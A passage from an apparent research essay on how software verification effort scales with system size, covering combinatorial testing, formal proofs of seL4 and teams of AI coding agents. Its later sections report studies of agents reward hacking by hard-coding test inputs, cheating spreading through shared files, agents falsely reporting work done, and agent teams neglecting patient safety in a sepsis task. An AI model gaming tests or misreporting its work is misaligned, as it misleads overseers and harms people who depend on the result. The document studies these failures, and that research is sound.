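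The same argument works for larger t. With k settings of v values each, the number of tests is roughly proportional to v^t × log k. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10^20 configurations. They estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. Covering any six inputs would take at least a million. The number of tests therefore depends far more on how many conditions a fault involves than on how many settings the system has.

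Going from 10 settings to 1,000 in the table multiplies the number of tests by 2.7, which gives a b of about 0.2. This strongly supports the view that automatic checks can contain the growth, but it only covers the number of tests. Each test probably takes longer to run in a larger program, and somebody has to know the right result. A crash is obviously wrong, but whether the shop charged the right price depends on the specification. Engineers also have to divide settings with continuous values, such as weight, into ranges, and tests can miss a fault that affects only part of a range treated as uniform.

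### When the order of events matters

Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering arrays may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. Such failures are common in distributed systems, which run on many computers at once. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 randomly chosen severe failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They worked out the smallest number of computers and of input events that would reproduce each one:

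| Smallest number needed | One | Two | Three | More than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 37% | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| Input events | 23% | 50% | 17% | 10% |

In one failure, a user uploaded a block of data to the file system HDFS, which labelled it version 100 and queued it for copying. The user then added to the block, which made it version 101, but the queue still listed version 100. When an engineer started a second computer, HDFS tried to copy version 100 to it from the first. The copy failed because the first computer now held version 101, so the system had only one copy of the data and could have lost it. The upload, the addition and the startup are all routine, and the failure occurs only when they happen in that order.

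Order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. With 50 kinds of event there are 117,600 ordered sequences of three different events, and with 100 kinds there are 970,200. If engineers tested each sequence separately, b would be about 3. A longer test can include many sequences, just as a covering array includes many pairs. If a test runs every kind of event once in random order, any given three have a one-in-six chance of occurring in the right order, so the number of tests could again grow logarithmically. But in practice, one event may stop a later one from having its usual effect, and many events must meet specific requirements, such as writing to a certain block. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe the space of events as immensely large.

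More encouragingly, a team can reproduce 98% of these failures with three computers, even though companies usually run the systems on far more. But most computers in such a system run copies of the same few programs, so each additional computer adds little that is new. A system with a thousand different components could be much harder to test. The finding also applies more to reproducing a known failure than to discovering it, since large installations have a greater variety of workloads and breakdowns.

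Yuan and colleagues found that simple tests of error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, so finding those faults didn't require a clever search through sequences. Some of the error-handling code was empty or contained only a note to finish it later.

### Features that work alone but not together

Telephone companies met a different problem when they began to sell optional features in the 1960s. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes many cases in which each feature works as designed but the combination goes wrong. For example, Call Blocking plays a ringing tone to a blocked caller while the subscriber's phone stays silent, and Voice Mail takes a message when nobody answers. If a subscriber has both features, Voice Mail will invite the blocked caller to leave a message.

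Each feature passes its own tests. The fault needs only two conditions, so it is easy to include in a covering array, but someone still has to decide whether a blocked caller should be able to leave a message. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network*, a 1989 paper from Bell Labs, describes working through these decisions feature by feature whenever a company adds a new feature. With this method, the effort grows with the number of pairs of features.

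How much this matters depends on how many pairs interact. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight common telephone features, which form 28 pairs, and found specified interactions in 20 of them. Some pairs interacted in more than one way, for a total of 37 interactions. If the same share of pairs interacted in a system with 50 features, engineers would have to resolve interactions in 875 pairs.

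Eight features are too few to establish that share, and telephones are an extreme case. Telephone features all modify the same basic service and rely on the same few signals. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling, for instance, both use a brief press of the hook, which can mean "switch to the other caller" or "add a new person". Features in a payroll program may have far less in common.

A general rule can also settle many pairs at once. Zave gives the example of features that respond to a busy line, such as forwarding the call or offering voice mail. If each feature has a priority and the system always applies the available feature with the highest priority, engineers can add a feature without changing the others. They make one decision for each feature instead of one for each pair, so this part of the effort grows linearly with the number of features. The rule works only if a single order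 of priority gives the right result in every situation, but in several of Zave's examples the right result depends on circumstances. For example, when Alice's phone forwards to Bob's and Bob's forwards to Carol's, a call for Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and has moved to Carol's office, but not if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday.

### Google's test load

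Superlinear growth can also come from repeating old tests. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that tested most of Google's two billion lines of code. Google originally tried to test every change separately, but the numbers of changes and tests were both growing roughly linearly over time, so the computation needed grew quadratically. If a company with 1,000 changes a day and 10,000 tests doubles both, running every test on every change takes 40 million runs a day instead of 10 million.

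Google tried to limit this growth by running only the tests that depended, directly or indirectly, on the code that had changed. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) write in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* that Google had assumed this would be enough to control demand, but by 2012 it was running short of machines. The selection was too broad. Memon and colleagues found that tests more than ten dependency steps from a change hardly ever broke, and that only 63,000 of 5.5 million affected tests ever failed during the period they studied.

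Google's solution was to test changes in batches. At an average of one change a second, a 45-minute batch contains about 2,700 changes, and each affected test runs once for the whole batch. If the number of batches per day stays fixed, the load grows only in proportion to the number of tests. However, developers wait longer to learn that they have broken something, up to nine hours in the worst cases that Memon and colleagues observed. When a test fails, the system also has to find which change caused it, but repeatedly halving a batch of 2,700 takes at most 12 further runs.

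Demand for test computation remained a problem after batching. Kondareddy and colleagues report that without such measures it would grow by a double-digit percentage every year. That growth is exponential over time, but it doesn't give a value for b, because Google's code and number of changes grow too. Google now also uses machine learning to pick the tests most likely to have broken and runs them more often. In an evaluation on three months of data, running a quarter of the tests found 85% of breakages. The median time to detect a newly broken test fell from 107 minutes to 37. The full set of tests still runs afterwards, so this speeds up detection without lowering the standard of testing.

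Neither paper fits a curve to test load against code size, so the quadratic growth comes only from Google's description of two trends. This growth is in computation, and most of it needs no human attention because over 99% of Google's tests pass, or fail only for unrelated reasons such as a slow server. Google has also automated part of the work on real breakages, namely finding and reversing the faulty changes.

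### How proofs grow

Formal proof holds assurance more nearly constant than testing does, because a proof has to cover every case the specification allows. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas (statements proved on the way to a larger result) from seL4 and two other large verification projects. They found that the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement.

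The researchers measured the size of a statement by counting the different definitions it relied on, including definitions used inside other definitions. For the proof, they counted every line needed to establish the lemma, including the proofs of earlier lemmas. Some statements mentioned definitions that their proofs never used, so the researchers also calculated an "idealised" size without those definitions. The idealised size fitted the curve better.

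Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, give the fitted curve for one of the projects, a formal model of a dialect of Java:

lines of proof = 0.12 × size² + 16.48 × size + 283.49

Doubling the size from 100 to 200 multiplies the proof by about 2.7, so b is 1.4. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the proof by about 3.8, so b is 1.9. As with the reviews of pairs of pull requests, measurements on small cases would underestimate how fast the effort eventually grows.

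The curve accounts for 71% of the variation in proof size in that project. When Blanchette and colleagues tried the same analysis on an archive of about 200 sets of proofs, it accounted for more than 70% in only 50 of them. In about half, it accounted for less than 50% or there was too little data. The best fits were mostly for software verification, but even among these fits the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. A team therefore can't use one project's curve to predict the effort for another.

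*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) combines three results from seL4 to relate human effort to code size. Specification size is proportional to code size, proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, and weeks of work are proportional to lines of proof. Together these suggest that effort grows with the square of code size. Klein and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the three studies measured different things: functions that programs can call, individual lemmas, and whole sections of the proof. All three also compared parts of finished projects, so they don't show how effort grew as seL4 itself became larger.

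Gernot Heiser, who helped develop seL4, finds the quadratic result intuitive. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), he explains that many proofs show that a property of the system always holds. The effort each proof takes depends on how much data affects that property and how much other code can change that data. Both increase as the system grows, so their product grows quadratically.

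Modules of a fixed size could again make the growth linear. If verifying a specification of size S takes S² units of work, verifying it as k equal, independent modules takes k × (S/k)² = S²/k, plus the work of proving that the modules fit together. Heiser doubts that this would help with seL4, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else. Designers of such systems move easily separable parts out of the core, so what remains is unusually hard to divide. seL4 may therefore be a poor guide to a typical business program, which has more separable parts.

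Heiser also corrects the usual figures for seL4, which Kleppmann cites. Engineers wrote about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof by hand, and the proof of seL4 itself took 11 of the 20 person-years. The other nine included substantial work on libraries that other projects can reuse. A second project of the same size should therefore take less work, but reuse doesn't change how verification effort grows within a project.

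The standard of assurance also has a large effect. Klein and colleagues report that the seL4 proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017, three times the original total, although the system still had only about 10,000 lines of C. Much of the new material proved additional properties, such as confidentiality, or covered new hardware. Plotting total proof size against code size over those years would give a very large b that had little to do with the size of the system.

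### What AI-written proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the human time these proofs require. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests the next step of a proof, and conventional tools repair rejected steps and discard unpromising ones. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a simpler approach in which Claude Code, a general coding agent, is given a whole lemma and writes the complete proof without a prescribed procedure.

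People still have to choose and check the statements to be proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude produced proofs with little human involvement, but that auditing the formal statements for a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole proof.

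None of this work measures how AI-written proofs grow with the specification, so the evidence shows less human effort but not a lower exponent. If proof size still grows with the square of specification size, a system with ten times seL4's specification would need about 16.5 million lines of proof, 100 times as many as engineers wrote for seL4. Agents could write the proof while people read a specification ten times as long, in which case b would be about 2 for computation and about 1 for human effort.

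How human proof effort grows depends on which proofs the agents fail to complete. If they fail on the same share of large and small lemmas, people have less to do, but their effort still grows quadratically. If they fail mainly on the largest lemmas, human effort could grow even faster than before, because larger systems are likely to have more of them. An overall benchmark success rate, such as 77.6%, doesn't show which case applies. Researchers could find out by reporting success rates by lemma size, along with the hours people spent on the failures.

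## Many agents building one codebase

A company can try to finish software sooner by putting more agents on the same project. Each agent makes decisions the others may not know about, so combining their changes and checking the result take extra work. The question is whether this extra work grows faster than the agents' output.

### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether two agents could add two features to a program as well as one agent could. The researchers wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent received one feature to add and its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other but couldn't see each other's work. A script then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were always compatible, although the researchers' own solutions to them conflicted in 77% of tasks.

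Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 that split two features between them succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. These reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two changes edit the same lines and can't be combined automatically, but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents avoided overlapping edits by agreeing on which lines each would edit, but they never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and they failed the task.

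Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42%, one agent explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the merged code. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for instance by leaving a question unanswered.

A smaller test on 46 tasks varied the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent's part had failed independently at a constant rate, the two-agent result would predict 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. If each pair of agents had failed independently at a constant rate, it would predict 32% and 10%. The actual results lie in between, suggesting that failures grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs. This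 is some evidence that interaction faults grow superlinearly, but it comes from only three sets of features. The agents also had no manager and couldn't inspect each other's code, whereas most real teams would have a manager and shared access to code.

### What a team costs

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, gave their teams more structure. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which others, then assigns parts that are ready to "engineer" agents. Each engineer edits a separate copy of the code, tests its work and submits it for merging into the main version. An engineer whose change causes a merge conflict has to resolve it. The team outscored a single agent on Commit0, where agents write Python libraries, and on PaperBench, where they reproduce research papers. On PaperBench, the team lost this advantage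 when the engineers shared one workspace, scoring 55.5%, slightly less than one agent working alone.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested newer models on building whole programs. A main agent could run up to 20 helpers at once. In the NL2Repo benchmark, the agents work from a written specification. In ProgramBench, they can also run the original program and compare its output with that of their own version.

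| Task and model | One agent | Team | Cost of the team relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 times |
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 times |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

In every row, the team's cost rose by a much larger factor than its score. But the table can't be used to estimate b, because both columns of scores describe the same programs and so don't show how the added cost of dividing the work changes as a program grows. The costs also cover both writing and checking the code.

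Lyu and colleagues counted one kind of check, in which an agent ran its own program and the original on the same input. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, teams using GPT-6.1 Sol typically ran 56 of these checks, compared with 19 for a single agent, and passed 2.8 percentage points more of the hidden tests. With the older GPT-5.6 Sol, much of a team's advantage seems to have come from checks that a single agent had skipped. For example, one agent rebuilt a database tool but never connected it to a database in its tests. Adding one instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before starting raised a single agent's average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, while using a team raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%.

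In Geng and Neubig's experiments, Commit0 scores rose when the team grew from two engineers to four but fell with eight, while the cost kept rising. They blame the drop on the work of combining closely related modules and on mistakes by the manager. On one library, two runs of the same system passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, apparently because the manager in the worse run never assigned a file that many tests relied on.

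On eight libraries, stricter checking by a manager that reviewed every round of work raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2%, but it also increased the running time from 37 minutes to 61.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger project at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Over two weeks in early 2026, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. They had no manager. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, prevented a second agent from claiming the same task. The agent then worked in its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and removed its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

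At first, many separate tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program. Progress stopped when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because this was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it didn't, the test could move some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let agents work on different bugs in different files again.

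Some pairs of files still failed only when the new compiler handled both. A set of 1,000 files contains 499,500 pairs, but once a test has revealed a failure, engineers can find the pair responsible in about 20 attempts by repeatedly halving the range of files they suspect, provided that only one pair causes the failure.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic pipeline that tested changes more strictly before accepting them. Carlini reports that repairs and new features still frequently broke existing functions, and concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. We would expect such breakage if each addition needed more checking than the last, but it could also result from a poor design or from a model that later ones have surpassed.

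The agents eventually produced a compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor, although it still relied on GCC for one step on one of them. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini wrote none of the compiler by hand and spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. GCC made that work much more effective by providing correct results to compare against. A company building a new product usually has no such reference.

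### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used many more agents to build a web browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. He told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Lin gives no cost in dollars, but the experiments used trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

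In the first design, agents chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. Agents kept the file locked for too long or forgot to unlock it, and 20 of them got no more done than two or three would have. A version without the lock ran more smoothly, but agents made small, safe changes and none took responsibility for difficult work.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design that worked. A planner agent divides the project into parts and can hand a part to a subplanner, which may divide it again. Worker agents carry out the resulting tasks in their own copies of the code and report only to the planner that requested the work. This resembles the layered teams that keep the number of connections roughly proportional to the number of components. Lin told Willison that most changes caused no merge conflicts.

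Lin also tried strict checking and gave it up. An agent that controlled the quality of all changes became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be correct was also slow, because a single typo could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin therefore let agents commit code with small errors and suggests that an agent fix the remaining errors before each release.

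According to Lin, the error rate stayed "small and constant" as the agents worked, which would suggest that the share of faulty changes did not rise with the size of the codebase. But Lin gives no figures, and the examples are mostly typos and mismatched calls, which a compiler reports immediately. Subtler interaction faults could have accumulated unnoticed. Cursor never meant the browser for real use, and its chief executive said only that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Spending just one minute reviewing each commit at that rate would have required 17 people working continuously.

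### The same database, built two ways

Cursor later redesigned its system and compared the two versions on a single task. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, had each version rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from 835 pages of documentation. Both versions had the same models and the same time limit, and a hidden set of tests measured the results. The contrast was greatest with the model Grok 4.5:

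| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Stopped after almost two hours | Four hours |
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Conflicts in the old system kept accelerating until Cursor stopped the run. Planners had duplicated each other's work, and the code contained three packages for SQL, the language for querying databases. The old system had about one conflict per commit. The new one had at most about half that, assuming it kept up its pace of commits, so most of the reduction in conflicts came from making far fewer commits.

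Better organisation also left less code to check. In another pair of runs, Claude Fable 5 planned the work and a cheaper model wrote the code. Both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The new system passed every test with all four combinations of models that Cursor tried, at costs between $1,339 and $10,565. This is good evidence that a team's organisation can change how much checking it needs, even when the task and the models stay the same. However, SQLite is an unusually favourable case because its 835 pages of documentation specify its behaviour in detail, and few companies start with a specification like that.

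InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI, who said that agents built ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code. His team used several layers of tests and reviewed pull requests in batches. Reviewing related changes together could help people notice interactions between them, but it could also tempt them to read each change less carefully. Yang also described problems with low-quality code and unsafe actions by agents.

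### Keeping the instructions up to date

Agents usually start each session without remembering earlier ones, so somebody has to record how the system works. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) measures the size of that record for the 108,000-line multiplayer simulation that ThinkNimble Research cites as a sign of its verification barrier. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, built the simulation with Claude Code in 70 days of part-time work. The project's general rules, specification documents and instructions for specialised agents came to about 26,200 lines, or nearly one for every four lines of code.

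Much of the specialists' work was checking. The code reviewer received 154 of the 432 recorded calls, more than any other specialist. Another specialist helped find a fault that made two players' computers calculate different results for the same event, although each result looked correct by itself. Five earlier attempts had failed. This specialist's instructions included a detailed account of how the computers stay synchronised, and it found three causes, including two internal clocks that updated at different rates.

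Keeping the documents up to date took one to two hours a week, or 10 to 20 hours over the project. Vasilopoulos usually asked an agent to update a document in the same session as the code, which took about five minutes. He also reviewed all the documents every two weeks. At least twice, an outdated document still led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, an agent's code calculated combat damage using an obsolete part of the program. The code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

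This upkeep took little time, but that time could grow faster than the code. If a project and its documents grow at a steady rate, each review of all the documents takes longer than the last, and total review time grows roughly with the square of the project's size. Google had the same problem when it ran every test on every change. As a partial solution, Vasilopoulos wrote a script that warns when code changes but its document doesn't, so reviewers could concentrate on the documents most likely to be wrong.

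### Team size at a fixed standard

None of these projects gives a value for b. Anthropic and Cursor did not compare teams of different sizes, and Vasilopoulos studied one developer on one program. Khatua and colleagues and Geng and Neubig varied the number of agents but did not hold the success rate constant. A team of eight that passes fewer tests than a team of four has delivered a worse product, and the reported cost of its work does not include the cost of fixing that product.

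The SQLite runs came closest to a fixed standard, since every run of the new system continued until all the tests passed. Cursor could repeat these runs with 10, 20 and 40 agents on databases of increasing size and record separately what it spent on writing, merging, testing and repair. It would also have to record the hours people spent preparing specifications and examining results.

### Do coordination problems have a mathematical limit?

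*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post on kirancodes.me by a researcher in software verification, argues that some limits on coordination between agents are mathematical and will remain even as models improve, whereas some researchers expect better models to solve these problems. A request such as "an app to track recipes" fits many programs, so when several agents each write a part, their parts all have to fit the same one. The post compares this to distributed consensus, in which separate computers have to agree on something even though messages may arrive late and some computers may fail.

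The post relies on two theorems. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer might crash, no deterministic method can guarantee that the others will reach agreement. Agents can likewise read messages late or get stuck in a command that never finishes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that if f participants may behave in any way, the rest are guaranteed to agree only if there are at least 3f + 1 participants in total. The post treats an agent that misunderstands the request as one of these unreliable participants. On this view, a team of ten agents could tolerate at most three that misunderstand the request.

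A central repository avoids the first problem for most decisions. Suppose two agents must decide whether the recipe app stores weights in grams or ounces, and each tries to record its choice in the main version. Git accepts the first change and rejects the second, because the second was based on an outdated copy. The second agent then reads the recorded choice and follows it. If the first agent crashes before recording anything, the second agent's choice goes through. In both cases the agents agree without waiting for each other, as long as the repository keeps working.

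kirancodes.me objects that a repository only settles which change comes first, and that some work is lost when a later change conflicts with it. That is true, and the old SQLite system shows how large the waste can be. But wasted work is a cost that better planning can reduce, so it doesn't make agreement impossible.

The second theorem fits software development less well. Agents don't normally choose a design by majority vote, and the post acknowledges that voting would be impractical when so many programs are possible. One correct test can expose a mistake that nine out of ten agents share. The post recommends tests and formal verification because they force an agent that has misunderstood the request to stop or correct itself. What the team can achieve then depends on how good its tests are. If no test covers a disagreement between agents, two parts that don't work together can still merge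 cleanly.

Neither theorem shows that verification effort grows faster than the codebase. The first already applies to two computers, and the second limits the share of unreliable participants to about a third, whether there are ten participants or a thousand. According to the post, smarter agents may "shrink the constants" without removing the limits. Smaller constants would mean a lower coefficient a, but nothing in the argument implies that b is above 1.

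## Systems made of interacting agents

The effort of testing each agent separately, as in unit testing, grows at most in proportion to the number of agents, and more slowly if many of them run the same model with the same instructions. If agents fail together in ways that they don't fail alone, the system needs further checking, and total effort could grow faster than the number of agents, depending on how quickly the number of such failures rises as agents are added.

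### A failure that no single agent shows

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Before choosing, each agent saw a random number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Both conditions used the same numbers and prompts overall, but grouped them differently. In two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity.

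Suppose two services can each handle five requests, and nine agents each send one request, choosing a service by coin toss. If each agent tosses its own coin, about eight of the nine requests succeed on average. If all nine follow the same toss, they all go to one service and only five succeed. In both systems, each agent chooses each service half the time, so an engineer who examined the agents one by one couldn't tell the systems apart.

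The groups always had nine agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups waste more.

### Cheating that spreads

Other failures start only in a group, but an engineer can reproduce them with one agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents in total, on agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and prohibited writing code for particular test inputs. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to make the faulty test pass.

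When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An engineer who had tested the agent alone would have badly underestimated the problem. But Vaid didn't need a live team to find most of these effects. In many of the experiments, the agent read a file that Vaid had prepared using code from an earlier cheater. Even one sentence made a difference. When agents working alone learned that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Engineers can find some group failures by testing one agent with realistic messages and files from imaginary teammates. The number of such tests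 need not grow faster than the number of agents, but engineers have to guess which messages and files to include.

The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Most of the effect came from the first cheat. One accepted cheat in the file raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only to 94%. The size of a team may therefore matter mainly because a larger team is more likely to contain somebody who cheats first. Suppose each agent has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, everyone then reads the same file, and agents respond at the rates of 94% and 4%. The expected number of cheats in the second round is:

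| Agents | Chance of at least one cheat in the first round | Expected cheats in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 69% | 10.5 |
| 64 | 99% | 60 |

Going from 4 agents to 16 multiplies the cheats by ten, an exponent of about 1.6, but going from 16 to 64 multiplies them by less than six, because nearly every large team already has a cheat. Faults would then grow faster than the number of agents at first, and in proportion to it later.

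Vaid's results neither confirm nor contradict this calculation. The live teams had 4 or 16 agents, but the main results combine the two sizes. Another experiment compared teams of 7 and 256 agents whose shared file was empty. Almost no agents cheated in either, so team size alone doesn't seem to cause cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of only six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. At most six of the 191 agents (3%) had the planted cheater as a neighbour, so something else must have caused most of the cheating in that first round. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours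 fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

Because each agent saw only six others, its exposure wouldn't increase if the network grew. If agents spontaneously start cheating at a constant rate, a network twice as large should have about twice as many cheats. Limiting what agents read could therefore keep that growth linear, much as limiting connections does for ordinary components.

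Checking agents' work doesn't fully stop cheating from spreading among them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. At that rate, each rejected cheat that three agents can read leads to about one more. An early warning from an honest teammate worked better. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

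### When nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of agents may act less safely than one agent running the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

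Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. Teams usually chose more savings and less safety than a single agent:

| Model | Drop in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |

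On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. Engineers therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even of the same team on another task. They have to test each team on each kind of task, which adds to verification effort.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the drop on diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had a language model read the records of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 percentage points to 4.

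That adjustment suggests the cause but doesn't prove it. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it identified. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

The sepsis failure looks much like skipped integration testing, since each coder could finish a sound module without anyone checking how the whole program affected patients. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by dedicated reviewers, by other coders, and by the manager, but the results stayed unreliable even when they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not on the recommender.

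In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting it, with the authority to change any module. Teams that wrote consulting proposals also behaved more ethically when they had a similar document and an independent ethics lead.

Having one safety lead per team takes little effort compared with assigning a reviewer to every coder or checking every pair of coders. But the lead has more to understand as the team grows, and Srinivasan and colleagues didn't measure how much more. Every software team had eight coders, so the study can't show whether the gap widens as more coders join.

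### Agents that serve different people

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each person a separate agent and let the agents message each other about a shared resource. It compared each group with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

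| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per person | One agent per person, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running AI jobs | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 people, but not with 16 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The remedies were a lead agent for the budget, a lead agent and a stated order of priority for the merge queue, and stricter booking instructions for the clinic. Separate agents can therefore do as well as a coordinator or better, but each environment needed its own remedy, and someone had to run the whole group and study its failures to find it.

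Paliskara and colleagues varied the number of agents in the budget task, using groups of 4, 8 and 16. Larger groups had more agents that never did anything:

| Model | Agents that acted, groups of 4 | Agents that acted, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66%, or 2.6 agents | 10%, or 1.6 agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82%, or 3.3 agents | 25%, or 4 agents |

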